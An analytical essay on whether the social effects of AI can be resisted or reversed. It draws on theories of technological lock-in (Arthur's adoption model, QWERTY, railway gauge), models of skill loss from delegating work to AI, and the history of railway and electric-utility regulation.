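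*AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of a method from its effect on society. In Narayanan's slides on the paper, invention produces methods such as large language models, innovation turns them into products such as code editors, and diffusion happens as people adopt the products and change how they work. Each stage takes time. A hospital can't use a better diagnostic model until someone has built it into a product, tested it on patients, trained the staff and settled who is liable for mistakes. Aalborg University's summary for students gives the conclusion that the change will unfold over decades and that existing institutions can keep it under human control. On this view, much of the balancing feedback would come from ordinary inspections, lawsuits and professional standards.

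Narayanan and Kapoor have continued to develop the argument, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they announced a book planned for 2027. Kapoor defended the thesis again in Future Knowledge's *AI As Normal Technology*, a conversation recorded in January 2026 that presents AI as infrastructure shaped by human institutions and incentives. Both statements came before the much more capable models of autumn 2026.

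Those models do not refute the theory, because it allows invention to run far ahead of use. There would be a stronger objection if AI also sped up the later stages, for example by writing the software that connects a model to a hospital's records and then training the staff. Competition might also lead companies to skip tests that used to slow them down. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical essay from 2026, suggests that the theory remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but its appeal is not evidence against it. The more useful test is how quickly organisations change their work after a new model appears, and whether regulators can learn from one generation of models before the next replaces it.

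### Large models as social technologies

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare large models to print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses what many buyers and sellers know into one number. A bureaucracy sorts complicated lives into categories. A large model condenses and rearranges what millions of people have written, so someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application indirectly draws on the writing of thousands of earlier applicants.

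All of these summaries leave things out, sometimes with serious consequences. Farrell and colleagues argue that central banks reduced the financial economy to a few variables and paid little attention to housing, where the 2008 crisis began. Large models may likewise work worst in rare or new situations, because they learn mostly from common ones. If the comparison between large models and institutions like central banks is right, AI can change institutions partly by becoming one of the ways a society organises knowledge and decisions.

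People eventually built other institutions to limit the harm from these earlier technologies, such as editors and libel laws for print, and deposit insurance and securities regulators for markets. Farrell and colleagues stress that these took sustained effort, worked unevenly and needed constant revision. Their history supports the view that societies can push back, but not that they do so automatically.

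They also argued that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents and that making them larger would not change this. That claim has held up less well, because companies now use large models in systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The comparison with institutions still works, since markets have enormous effects without being agents. But unlike prices, these systems can make plans and carry them out, so the rules people developed for print and markets may not be enough.

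### Whether resistance will still have leverage

Someone who believes in gradual disempowerment can accept this history and still doubt that it will repeat. Hobsbawm's account partly supports that doubt. Employers usually introduced machines in good times, when opposition was weaker. By the time trade slumped, they had recruited new workers to run the machines, and the old hand workers could only attack from outside. The shearmen resisted longer because they were highly skilled and kept much of their control over the labour market. If AI systems ran the new machines, displaced workers could not hope to persuade their replacements to join a strike.

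The machine-breakers also benefited from other people's silence. Hobsbawm writes that nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced a single Luddite, although many small employers must have known who they were. AI surveillance could make such silence much less useful. A government that could rely on robots would not have to worry about local officials sympathising with rioters, as ministers did in 1830.

Still, the Swing labourers had no scarce skills, and farmers could replace much of their winter work. They relied on their ability to damage property and on the sympathy of some people with more power. Both might be less effective against guarded data centres.

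Jedlička's emphasis on expectations makes it more plausible that people would act while they still have leverage. The workers Hobsbawm describes often failed to do so because prosperity had weakened their opposition. A public that expects AI to take its jobs might act before a slump begins.

Even a successful backlash might redirect AI without stopping it. The knitters spared standard frames because they wanted better terms, and the screenwriters sought rules on how studios use AI. Many American voters want more regulation, but if they won strict limits on public chatbots, developers could still sell the same models to companies and armies. Restrictions in one country could also move AI development to another. Rules that made AI more acceptable might help it spread, just as deposit insurance gives people a reason to trust banks.

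### Where the four views part

The four views differ on whether people can reverse the changes, whether pushback will keep pace with them, whether influence depends on being needed, and whether AI will come to make the decisions itself.

| Question | Institutions drift | Deliberate entrenchment | Competition decides | Societies push back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can people reverse the changes? | Less and less, perhaps never | Not if the founders succeed | They can change particular laws, but hardly the pressure to adopt AI | Often, though conflict may come first |
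| Does counter-pressure keep pace? | No, because AI weakens it | Not against a ruler with loyal AI | Only if rivals accept limits too | It may, and it may even come before the technology |
| Does influence depend on being needed? | Largely | Rulers need supporters only until AI can replace them | Societies keep what helps them compete | Partly, but organisation and sympathy also count |
| Does AI make the decisions? | More and more, as people delegate | It carries out the founders' goals | Wherever that gives an advantage | People can still decide how to use it |

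The English cases suggest that protest can slow the adoption of a technology without permanently reversing it. Protesters won delays and concessions, but the threshing machine came back. A ten-year delay is much more valuable if people use it to build new institutions than if they only wait.

Whether societies can push back in time depends on how fast they respond and how fast AI changes. If legislators need five years to respond to a harm and AI changes substantially every year, their law will be designed for systems that are several generations old. Slow adoption would give them more time even if research moved quickly.

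The Swing labourers, like the pensioners, had influence beyond the value of their current work, but they too lived in a society where most other people still worked.

The answer on decision-making affects the other three. Strikes, votes and riots work by persuading or frightening people who can change course. If officials and directors can still reject an AI system's recommendations, the public can put pressure on them. If they can't, persuading them will change little unless people can also regain control of the systems.

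## Whether early choices become hard to reverse

Protesters who delay a technology gain time to choose another course, but that time is less useful if early users have meanwhile made the technology so convenient that everybody else wants it too. The economist W. Brian Arthur published the standard model of this process in 1989, after setting out much of it in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). In the model, two evenly matched technologies compete until one gets every new user, and nobody can predict which one it will be.

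### How Arthur's model works

Suppose offices are choosing between two programs, A and B. They arrive one at a time in random order, and each buys one program and keeps it. Half of the offices do work that suits A, and they value A at 10 and B at 8 when neither program has any users. The other half value B at 10 and A at 8. Each earlier user of a program adds 0.1 to its value for everybody, perhaps because more people know how to fix it. The economic historian Douglas Puffert uses the same values in his survey *Path Dependence*.

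At first, each office buys its favourite. An office that prefers A will keep buying it until B is 20 users ahead, because 20 × 0.1 = 2, which cancels the original difference. At exactly 20 the office is indifferent, and in this example it then joins the larger group. From then on every office buys B and each sale increases B's lead, so A never gets another customer. If A gets 20 ahead first, the same thing happens to B.

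Until one side reaches 20, each arrival moves the lead up or down by one, like a coin toss. Let *d* be A's lead and *E*(*d*) the average number of further adoptions before lock-in. The next adoption changes the lead to *d* + 1 or *d* − 1 with equal probability, so:

*E*(*d*) = 1 + ½*E*(*d* + 1) + ½*E*(*d* − 1)

Since *E* is zero at leads of 20 and −20, the solution is *E*(*d*) = 400 − *d*². From an even start, lock-in therefore takes 400 adoptions on average. About half of such markets would lock in within roughly 300 adoptions, and a few very long contests raise the average. The chance that A wins is (20 + *d*)/40.

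| A's lead | Chance that A wins | Average further adoptions before lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 400 |
| 5 | 62.5% | 375 |
| 10 | 75% | 300 |
| 15 | 87.5% | 175 |
| 20 | 100% | 0 |

If the first five offices all happen to prefer A, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 62.5%, although neither program has become better suited to anyone's work. The same offices arriving in a different order might have produced the opposite result.

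The timing of government action matters too. Suppose A is 30 users ahead. Offices that originally preferred B now value A at 1 more than B, so a subsidy of 0.5 for B changes nothing. A subsidy slightly above 1 would win those offices back, but each further sale of A raises the amount needed by 0.1. A subsidy above 5 would win over every new customer and eventually drive out A. Arthur concluded that a government with a clear favourite should act at the start, but he recognised that nobody may know then which technology deserves support.

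### What makes lock-in certain

In Arthur's model, one technology wins with probability one, but only under strong assumptions. New adopters never stop arriving, and each additional user adds as much value as the last. Adopters must choose when they arrive, cannot switch later, and consider only present conditions. Nobody owns either technology, so no company can cut its price to attract early users.

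If only 100 offices ever buy a program, the chance that either program gets 20 offices ahead is about 9%. If users stop adding value after the first 15, a program's popularity can be worth at most 1.5, which is too little to outweigh a preference of 2, so both programs survive. Arthur noted that cotton manufacturers kept using two kinds of spinning machine into the 1920s because they had access to different grades of cotton.

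History also matters less when one technology suits more people than the other. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives a formula for the chance that each technology wins when the groups preferring them are unequal in size. In this example, if 51% of offices prefer A, its chance of winning from an even start is 69%. If 55% prefer it, the chance is 98%, so the winner is easy to predict, although lock-in is still certain.

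To show that a small accident decided the outcome, a researcher needs evidence that the alternatives were closely matched and that the advantage from popularity grew large enough to outweigh people's preferences.

### The QWERTY keyboard

The most famous supposed case of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which Paul David described in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Christopher Sholes, an American printer, rearranged the keys on his typewriter so that its typebars would jam less often. Remington began making the machine in 1873, but at the start of the 1880s the United States had little more than 5,000 typewriters with this layout. Some competing machines had no typebars, so they didn't need QWERTY. Two of them, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, used a layout whose main row contained DHIATENSOR, ten letters that can spell more than 70% of English words. Even so, between 1895 and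 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option.

David attributed this to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and which teachers first adapted to the Remington. Offices bought QWERTY machines because they could hire typists who knew the layout, and people learned it because offices had the machines. He identified three conditions that produced lock-in: the machines and the typists' skills had to match, the system became cheaper to use as it spread, and training was expensive to undo. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, so they adapted the machines to the typists.

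David thought the industry had settled too early on "the wrong system". August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, had patented a different keyboard layout in the 1930s. David cited US Navy experiments in which the layout's extra speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days.

In Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis describe serious problems they found after tracking down the Navy's report. Fourteen typists went from 32 words a minute to 56 after 83 hours on Dvorak's keyboard, a gain of 75%. A group of 18 who practised on QWERTY gained 28%. But the experimenters compared the Dvorak group's first and last tests, while for the QWERTY group they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost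 half. Dvorak, who owned the patent, was also the Navy's leading expert on such studies, and another researcher, Earle Strong, reported that Dvorak had run the experiment himself.

Strong carried out a new trial for the US government in the 1950s. Ten typists needed more than 25 days of training on the Dvorak keyboard, at four hours a day, to regain their old QWERTY speed. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, who improved faster. Strong concluded that retraining would never pay for itself. The sample was small, but later studies at Western Electric and Oregon State University also found that typists needed about 100 hours to regain roughly their old speed.

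This evidence refutes the claim that offices were ignoring an enormous, easy gain, but it doesn't explain why QWERTY won. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that typists on other machines also won speed contests, so a single Remington victory in 1888 could not have decided the outcome. Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's main argument, which was about who taught touch typing. They suggested that rival manufacturers could have trained typists themselves, but gave no evidence that any did so before QWERTY became standard.

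Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, disputes that QWERTY was an inferior accident. He finds that QWERTY and its foreign relatives, such as the French AZERTY, were efficient solutions to the problems of their time and place. A better layout could still be available now. Estimates of QWERTY's present disadvantage range from almost nothing to about 10%, and Puffert accepts that for existing typists the drawbacks of switching would probably outweigh the benefits.

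Liebowitz and Margolis also have some experimental support. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested how often people in a laboratory market stay with an inferior product and found no cases, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). This is evidence against the idea that markets easily get stuck with inferior products, but it is less informative about new technologies. An experimenter can design one product to be better, while the first typewriter buyers had to guess which layout would suit typists decades later.

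### Three degrees of path dependence

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a mistake. Liebowitz and Margolis divide path dependence into three degrees:

- First-degree path dependence does no harm to efficiency. Drivers in one country keep left and drivers in another keep right, and each rule works.
- Second-degree path dependence leads to a result that people later regret, but they could not have foreseen the problem, or fixing it would cost more than it was worth.
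- Third-degree path dependence is an avoidable error, in which people could have known about a better option and reached it at an acceptable cost, but did not.

They doubt that third-degree cases occur often, because an avoidable error gives somebody a chance to make money. Another of Arthur's examples shows why. Everybody values technology A at 10 and B at 4 before either has users. Each user adds 0.1 to the value of A or 0.3 to the value of B, so B would be far better if it became popular. If adopters look only at the present, the first chooses A, the next has even more reason to choose it, and nobody adopts B.

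A company that owned B could change this by paying the first customers to choose it. The first would need a payment of 6, the next 5.7, and so on, until B had 20 users and matched A's starting value of 10. The payments would total about 63. After 90 adoptions, B would be worth 31 to each new customer while A was still worth 10, so the owner could easily recover the money through higher prices. But the owner would have to know at the start how much B would improve, and investors would have to believe it.

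Puffert replies that in many of the important cases, nobody had that knowledge. David had argued that lock-in can happen before people learn what each option is worth. Liebowitz and Margolis would call such a case second-degree path dependence and deny that the market had failed. They may be right, but a society could still be stuck with a much worse technology than it would have had if events had happened in a different order. If decisions about AI led to a bad result that was hard to change, it would be little comfort that nobody had made an avoidable error.

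### Railway gauge

Railways are a better test than keyboards because the gauge, or distance between the rails, is easy to measure and people have changed it many times. The engineer George Stephenson had worked on a mining tramway near Newcastle with a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, and he used the same gauge for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became a model for others. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. More than half of the world's railway routes now have Stephenson's gauge, although Puffert reports that many engineers would choose a wider one if they could start again.

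No track or train from the 1830s is still in ordinary service, but the gauge is still used because a railway rarely replaces all its track and trains at once, so each new piece has to fit the old ones. Building a new line to the same gauge as its neighbours also lets trains run through without passengers changing or workers moving the freight.

In Britain, the Great Western Railway chose a gauge of about 7 feet. A government commission found in the 1840s that its trains were faster, but about seven times as many miles of railway already used the narrower gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches. Parliament's Gauge Act of 1846 required the narrower gauge for new passenger lines in Great Britain and a gauge of 5 feet 3 inches for those in Ireland. But the Act allowed exceptions and did not force the Great Western to convert, and the company kept some broad-gauge track until 1892.

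Railways in the American South changed much faster. Most had a gauge of 5 feet, which separated them from the rest of the country's network. Their managers agreed on a date, and workers altered trains and prepared the track in advance. Over about two days from 31 May 1886, workers then moved one rail three inches inward along most of the southern network. Accounts of the length converted range from about 11,500 to 13,000 miles. The new gauge of 4 feet 9 inches was close enough to the standard for the same trains to use both.

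The southern companies were able to change gauge because they acted together. A company that converted alone would have cut itself off from its neighbours, but converting together gave each company access to the national network. The change was also relatively cheap, and there was an obvious standard to adopt. The conversion is weaker evidence of how easily people could abandon a standard that everybody already uses. Puffert finds that wherever railways resolved a difference in gauge, they settled on one of the earliest gauges, and that no significant part of the world has escaped the influence of those early choices.

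Other countries waited until conversion had become very expensive. Spain's different rail gauge became more of a nuisance as its economy integrated with the rest of Europe's, but the estimated $5 billion cost discouraged conversion. Australia and Argentina each still had three regional gauges when Puffert wrote.

Laws can also keep an inefficient technology in use. British railways carried coal in small, old-fashioned wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. Puffert reports Scott's estimate that larger wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56%. But collieries owned many of the old wagons, and the law required railways either to carry them at set rates or to pay generous compensation. The railways also needed to replace a large proportion of the wagons before they could save much. The old wagons were replaced only after the government nationalised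 both the railways and the mines. This may be a third-degree error, depending on whether changing the law earlier would have been worthwhile.

### Why politics may be stickier than markets

The wagon owners had legal rights as well as equipment, which made change harder. In his 2000 article on increasing returns, Pierson gave several reasons to expect path dependence to be stronger in politics than in markets. A citizen who dislikes a law can't switch to another one the way an office can switch software. Changing a law requires many people to act together, and each may prefer to let others do the work. People who have already organised around an arrangement also have contacts, staff and expectations that a new movement would have to build from nothing.

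Political winners can also use their authority to increase their power. A governing party may redraw electoral districts, for example, or decide who sits on a regulator's board. Mistakes are harder to identify in government than in business, because a government has many goals and no single measure like profit. Politicians often care most about the next election, while the benefits of reform may take much longer to appear. People who write constitutions and treaties often make them hard to amend so that opponents can't immediately reverse them.

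AI laws could also become hard to reverse. If a government created a licensing system for AI developers, the licensed companies would hire compliance staff, officials would build careers around the system, and other laws might refer to it. Companies that had paid to meet the requirements might then defend those requirements against new competitors. Similarly, Social Security helped create the pensioners' movement that later protected it.

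Other political scientists, including Kathleen Thelen and James Mahoney, reply that this account makes institutions look too stable between crises. Reformers can add new rules beside old ones until the additions matter more than the original. Officials and courts can use an old rule for a new purpose, as when a judge applies product liability law to a chatbot. An unchanged rule can also have a different effect as circumstances change. For instance, a law that covers AI models above a fixed amount of computing power will cover more companies as computing gets cheaper.

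These criticisms weaken the case for institutional lock-in, but gradual change can remove protections as well as bad rules. For example, a law might still require a doctor to approve an AI system's diagnosis after hospitals have stopped giving doctors time to read it. Gradual disempowerment could therefore happen through institutions that appear locked in.

### Chips, data centres and model weights

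Developers' choice of chips partly fits Arthur's model. Much AI software relies on CUDA, a programming system for Nvidia's chips. The more people use it, the more tools and experienced engineers are available to the next user. But chips become outdated within several years, so companies have regular opportunities to change supplier. The largest can afford to rewrite their software, and Google trains its models on chips it designed itself. Switching may be a serious obstacle for small companies, but AI that writes code well could make it cheaper to move software from one chip to another.

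Data centres last longer than the chips inside them. A company that has paid for a building and its power supply has reason to keep using them, even if it would not build them again, and it can usually install new chips. The political effects may last longer still, since a town that relies on a data centre's taxes has a reason to oppose rules that would close it. Nuclear reactors and electric utilities left comparable commitments. But a data centre can run many kinds of model, so building one does not settle which abilities developers pursue or what limits they put on their systems.

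Jedlička traces today's concentration of AI research to a chain of earlier events. American military funding helped to create the internet, and public research spending and tax relief supported the technology boom that followed. Companies and entrepreneurs who grew rich in that boom later funded developers such as OpenAI. This account makes it plausible that early public choices influenced who leads AI now, but it doesn't show that a different policy in the 1990s would have produced different leaders. Showing that would require some way to compare the two histories.

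A company makes a model open by publishing its weights, the numbers it learned in training, which let anyone who has them run the model. A company that keeps the weights private can publish them later, but once it has published them, it can't retrieve the copies that other people have downloaded. The influence of this irreversible decision may still be brief, because few people may want to use the model after a few years. But if the weights gave people a dangerous ability, that ability could remain available long after better models had appeared.

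### Relying on AI

People who delegate work to AI may also lose the skill they would need to stop. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model this as a feedback loop between a person's skill, *θ*, and the share of tasks they delegate, *p*, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Practice raises skill and delegation lets it decay. People delegate more when the AI does better than they do, and less when it does worse. If *θ*ₐ is the AI's skill, the two rates of change are:

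d*θ*/d*t* = *θ*(1 − *θ*)[(1 − *p*)(1 − *θ*) − Δ*pθ*]

d*p*/d*t* = *κp*(1 − *p*)[(1 − *θ*)² − (1 − *θ*ₐ)²]

Δ sets how fast unused skill decays, and *κ* sets how fast people change their habits. In the first equation, (1 − *p*)(1 − *θ*) is what a person learns from the tasks they still do, and Δ*pθ* is what they forget by delegating the others. The second equation compares the person's expected errors with the AI's.

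In the model, people who delegate a fixed share of their work to AI all end up at the same skill level, wherever they start. If they adjust the share based on results, there are two stable outcomes. Depending on where they start, they either become fully skilled and delegate nothing, or lose their skill and delegate everything.

Suppose two people have the same skill as the AI, 0.5, and Δ is 2. At that skill level, the dividing line is delegating a third of their tasks (*p* = 1/3). The person who starts by delegating 30% learns slightly faster than they forget, becomes better than the AI, and so uses it less and improves further. The person who starts at 40% forgets slightly faster than they learn, falls behind the AI, and so relies on it more.

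Better AI makes the low-skill outcome more likely. If the AI's skill rises to 0.8, even a person with a skill of 0.8 has to start below 11% delegation to avoid that outcome. The limit is no higher for a person with a skill of 0.5, so the user who was safe at 30% no longer is. Huang and Vishnoi also show that using AI can improve work at first but later make it worse than it would have been without AI, which would make the danger hard to notice from early results.

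The equations describe a possible mechanism, and Huang and Vishnoi don't claim to have calibrated them to human behaviour. Huang and Vishnoi assume that a fully skilled person is always better than the AI, which is already doubtful for many tasks. If the AI were better than anyone could become, delegation might never reduce the quality of the work, but people would still lose some of their ability to check the AI or refuse its help.

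The loop can also be reversed. If a rule held delegation at 10%, skill in this example would move towards 0.82, even for someone who had lost most of it. A hospital could, for example, require its doctors to diagnose some patients without AI, but it might have to accept slower or worse diagnoses while they practised. If it were under pressure to cut costs, it would be tempted to drop the requirement.

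*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) examines how such choices could add up across a society. Each person may sensibly accept an AI system's answer without checking it, because checking takes time and mostly benefits others. If everybody does this, shared standards of evidence decline, although most people would prefer a world where everyone checked. Hila calls this "sociotechnical lock-in" and models it as a prisoner's dilemma, the same kind of problem as two countries racing to develop AI.

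Hila argues that professional norms and institutional rules can improve the result by requiring people to check. He also treats these outcomes as only locally stable, so a large enough change, such as a run of obvious AI errors, could change people's habits. This is a weaker kind of lock-in than Arthur's, where the leader's advantage keeps growing. It might still last a long time if people who lacked practice found the errors hard to recognise.

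### Switching costs and permanence

In Arthur's model, the winner keeps its market forever partly because no new technology ever arrives. Suppose A has won and has 300 users, so the offices that like it best value it at 40. A new program worth 50 from the start would take all of A's new customers. If A already had 1,000 users, it would be worth 110 and the new program would fail. How long a technology stays in place therefore depends on how many users it has and how much better its eventual rivals are. Most real advantages from popularity also level off, which makes it easier for a much better rival to succeed.

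Sometimes a convention outlasts the equipment it was designed for. Computers replaced typewriters without replacing QWERTY. A computer user can change the layout for almost nothing, yet few do. Liebowitz and Margolis take this as a sign that other layouts offer little, while David's theory suggests that people's training was always the real obstacle. Both could be true, since even a modest amount of retraining is unattractive when the benefit is small.

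Whether a switching cost is worth paying can also change over time. If converting a railway costs 100 and saves 5 a year, the conversion takes 20 years to pay for itself. If traffic doubles and the saving rises to 10 a year, it takes 10 years. Growth can therefore make switching worthwhile sooner, as it did in the American South, unless the cost of conversion grows just as quickly.

None of these cases comes close to permanent lock-in. Stephenson's gauge has lasted about two centuries because changing it isn't worth the trouble, and people could still change it if the benefits became large enough. The AGI-based institutions that Finnveden and colleagues describe, however, would actively stop people from switching.

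Reliance on AI lies somewhere between the two. The southern railways could convert in two days because they had workers who knew how to move the rails, managers who could agree on a date, and a standard they knew would work. A government office that had delegated its work to AI for 20 years might have the money to change but nobody who could do the job or judge whether someone else was doing it well. It could train new people if it could find teachers and keep running while the trainees learned.

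## What earlier technologies did to the institutions that governed them

In the United States, the companies that ran railways and the people who built power stations, cars and nuclear reactors changed the laws and agencies that governed their industries. These four industries offer some of the closest precedents for a loop in which a technology changes the institutions that govern it, and those institutions then shape the technology. All four loops eventually weakened, often for reasons that no legislator had planned.

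### Railways and the first federal regulator

American railways relied on government almost from the start. Between 1850 and 1871 Congress granted more than 100 million acres of public land to support them. Companies could sell the land or borrow against it to build track, and the track raised the value of the land they still owned. Public policy and construction therefore reinforced each other.

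Running a railway line hundreds of miles long took layers of salaried managers. According to Hirsh and Sovacool's *Technological Systems and Momentum Change*, the historian Alfred Chandler saw the railway company as the model for modern big business. The companies eliminated regional competitors and gained great political power. In 1883 they replaced dozens of local times with a few time zones, 35 years before Congress made the zones law.

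Many customers resented the railways' power. A railway might charge a farmer more for a short journey on a line without competitors than it charged a merchant for a longer one between two cities. According to *Commissions To Control Railroads*, a New York legislative committee found in 1879 that railways treated customers unequally in every part of the state. Several states set up commissions to control rates, but in 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that they had no authority over traffic between states, which made up most railway traffic. Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act the next year.

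The Interstate Commerce Act required "just and reasonable" rates and created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first independent federal regulator and later a model for many others. The commission's early powers were weak. If a railway ignored a ruling, the commission had to sue in a federal court, as the University of Groningen's *The Interstate Commerce Act* explains. The commission could also exempt companies from the ban on charging more for short journeys than for long ones. In *The Railroad Empire*, Faulkner blames unsympathetic judges and the railways' constant opposition for making the Act almost useless.

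In *Railroads and Regulations, 1877-1916*, first published in 1965, Kolko (2015) argued that the railways encouraged federal regulation because they could not keep their own rates and profits stable. This contradicts the usual account, in which farmers and merchants demanded regulation and the railways fought it.

An invented example shows why railways might have wanted help. Suppose moving a carload costs a railway $4 in fuel and wages, plus $6 towards the track and interest on loans. The railway needs $10 to survive, but once the track is built, any price above $4 is better than running the train empty. Two competing lines could therefore push each other's prices down towards $4, and go bankrupt. Railways tried to prevent this by forming "pools", agreements to share traffic or income, but each member could gain by secretly cutting its prices. A government could have solved the problem by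 enforcing minimum rates.

The 1887 Act banned pools, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that railways got the law they wanted. Kolko's argument fits some later laws better. Railways supported a 1903 law against secret discounts, which large customers had been forcing them to give, but many opposed a 1906 law that let the commission set maximum rates. So the industry apparently wanted regulation that limited competition, and got some of it along with controls it did not want.

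The commission became much stronger from 1906, and it outlasted the monopoly that had justified it. When trucks began to take the railways' freight, Congress put interstate trucking under the commission in 1935, with the railways' support. Railways still needed permission to change many rates or close unprofitable lines. *Slow Train Coming?*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, says that a century of severe regulation nearly ruined the industry before the Staggers Act of 1980 removed most of it. Competition from publicly financed roads also did much of the damage, but the rules made it harder for railways to respond.

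### Samuel Insull asks for regulation

The evidence that the electricity industry wanted to be regulated is much clearer. Samuel Insull, once Thomas Edison's assistant, took over the Chicago Edison Company in 1892, when it was one of about thirty electricity suppliers in the city. By 1907 the company had absorbed nearly all the others.

Insull's method depended on the cost of generating equipment, which a company has to pay for even when the equipment is idle. Suppose a city's lamps need 100 units of power in the evening and its streetcars need 80 units at other times of day. Two separate plants would need a total capacity of 180, while a single plant could serve both with 100. Insull offered the streetcar companies very low prices to fill the hours when his equipment was idle, then used the savings to cut other prices and attract more customers. *From Insull to Enron* (2005) reports that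 his price fell from 20 cents a kilowatt-hour in 1892 to 2.5 cents in 1909.

City politics threatened this plan. Chicago's council decided who could run wires under the streets, and politicians expected payment for their help. When Insull refused to pay, the council granted a fifty-year franchise to a new company, Commonwealth Electric, hoping that he would buy it out at a high price. The politicians then discovered that he already had the exclusive right to buy from every American maker of electrical equipment. The new company could not get the equipment it needed to operate, and Insull bought it, with its franchise, for $50,000.

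In 1898 Insull told his industry's trade association that "acute competition necessarily frightens the investor," according to the excerpts in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *1898's Historic Speech*. He proposed that each area have a single supplier, with a public body setting prices at cost plus a reasonable profit. The public would keep the right to buy the company at a fair price.

Few of Insull's colleagues liked the idea of state regulation until cities began to build their own power plants. The number of municipal systems rose from 400 in 1896 to more than 1,250 in 1906. In 1907 the trade association endorsed regulation by state commissions, which it wanted kept free of local political influence. The National Civic Federation, a reform group with Insull on its executive committee, recommended regulated monopolies the same year. John Commons, an economist who had worked on the Federation's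 study, drafted the law that created Wisconsin's system of utility regulation. Within a few years more than thirty states had passed similar laws.

*Samuel Insull and the Movement for State Utility Regulatory Commissions* (McDonald, 1958) presents Insull as a realist with an outstanding record of public service. Hirsh and Sovacool are more critical, arguing that utility managers "captured" the commissions, meaning that the regulators came to serve the companies they were supposed to control. Legislators gave the commissions too little money to match the companies' lawyers and consultants. Falling prices also made it easy for everyone to believe that regulation was working.

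Both accounts could be right. Customers gained a great deal from larger power stations, and the commissions gave investors the security to pay for them. But the commissions also made it harder for anyone to try a different kind of electricity system.

### Technological momentum

Thomas Hughes, a historian of technology, used the electricity industry to develop his idea of "technological momentum". A large technology includes companies, regulators, university courses, investors and the habits of its users as well as machines, and all of these tend to keep it growing in the same direction. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) quotes his point that such organisations "shape and are shaped by the technical core of the system", which is also what co-production means.

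On this theory, determinism becomes more accurate as a technology ages. People can direct a young technology fairly easily, but changing an older one means changing many organisations at once, most of which have something to lose. People can still redirect a technology's momentum, though, and Hughes rejected the idea that society is helpless against technology. American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve* gives one of his examples, in which nervous councils in small English towns delayed electrification for years.

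A growing system gains momentum partly by taking over things that used to influence it from outside. Simon Fraser University's *Momentum* gives the example of large companies that buy their suppliers and try to control their workers' unions. In electricity, the most important of these influences was the regulator. Hughes noted in *Managing Change* that the engineers who built regional power systems treated finance, new institutions and political power as ways to bring their technology into use.

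The system also favoured some inventions over others. Hughes called an invention "conservative" if it improved the existing system, and "radical" if it threatened the people who ran it. Larger steam turbines were conservative inventions. Insull's company installed a 5-megawatt turbine in 1905 and a 208-megawatt one in 1929, and by 1965 American utilities were buying 1,000-megawatt machines. Each increase in size made power cheaper, which encouraged people to use more of it and gave utilities a reason to buy still larger machines.

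### Breaking up the holding companies

State commissions could not easily control companies that operated across many states. From 1912 Insull used a holding company, Middle West Utilities, to buy suppliers far from Chicago. A holding company exists mainly to own shares in other companies, and stacking several of them lets a few people control a large industry with little of their own money.

Suppose a power company is worth $100 million, and half of that comes from bonds and nonvoting shares. The voting shares are then worth $50 million, and an investor can control the company by buying slightly more than half of them, for about $25 million. If a holding company raises this $25 million in the same way, an investor can control the holding company with about $6.3 million. Adding another holding company on top reduces the amount needed to control the original $100 million company to about $1.6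 million.

Insull also turned customers into political allies. During the First World War he ran Illinois's war publicity, and afterwards moved the same staff to a campaign for the utilities. *From Insull to Enron* reports that the number of people in the state with utility shares or bonds rose from 50,000 in 1919 to nearly 500,000 in 1921. His publicity chief said openly that politicians who attacked utilities were being made aware of the number. These owners had a reason to defend the companies but little say in running them, because most of the shares sold to the public carried no votes.

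The 1929 crash exposed how fragile these pyramids were. If a power company's profits fell, the companies above it might be unable to pay their debts. Fifty-three utility holding companies with $1.7 billion in securities went into bankruptcy or receivership, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Chasing the Devil Around the Stump*. By 1932 three groups, including Insull's, controlled nearly half of the country's electricity generation. The Federal Trade Commission had begun investigating the industry in 1928 and eventually published 84 volumes of evidence.

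Congress responded with the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935. Karst explains in *Public Utility Holding Company Act 49 Stat. 803 (1935)* that the act let the Securities and Exchange Commission restrict a company to a single region. Under the act's "death sentence" clause, the commission could dissolve a company that failed to show within five years that it was useful locally.

The industry fought the law in Congress and then in the courts. Congress received many messages opposing the bill, which turned out to come largely from lobbyists who had signed citizens' names without telling them. *Public Utilities Holding Company Act* reports that the scandal led to the first law requiring lobbyists to disclose their spending. More than a hundred companies then sued to stop enforcement, and the Supreme Court upheld the Act's registration rules only in 1938. Electric Bond and Share, which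 led the legal fight, did not finish breaking up until 1961, according to Encyclopedia.pub. Congress repealed the Act in 2005.

A democracy dismantled one of its most powerful industries, but it took an economic collapse, a seven-year investigation and decades of enforcement. The Act changed who owned the power stations more than how they worked. Utilities remained regulated monopolies and kept building larger plants.

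That momentum weakened only when the machines stopped improving. By the 1960s the best steam plants turned about 40% of their fuel's energy into electricity, but they broke down too often to be worth it, and the largest turbines had similar problems. After fuel prices rose sharply in 1973, utilities that had lowered their prices for decades had to ask for increases, and customers turned against the utilities.

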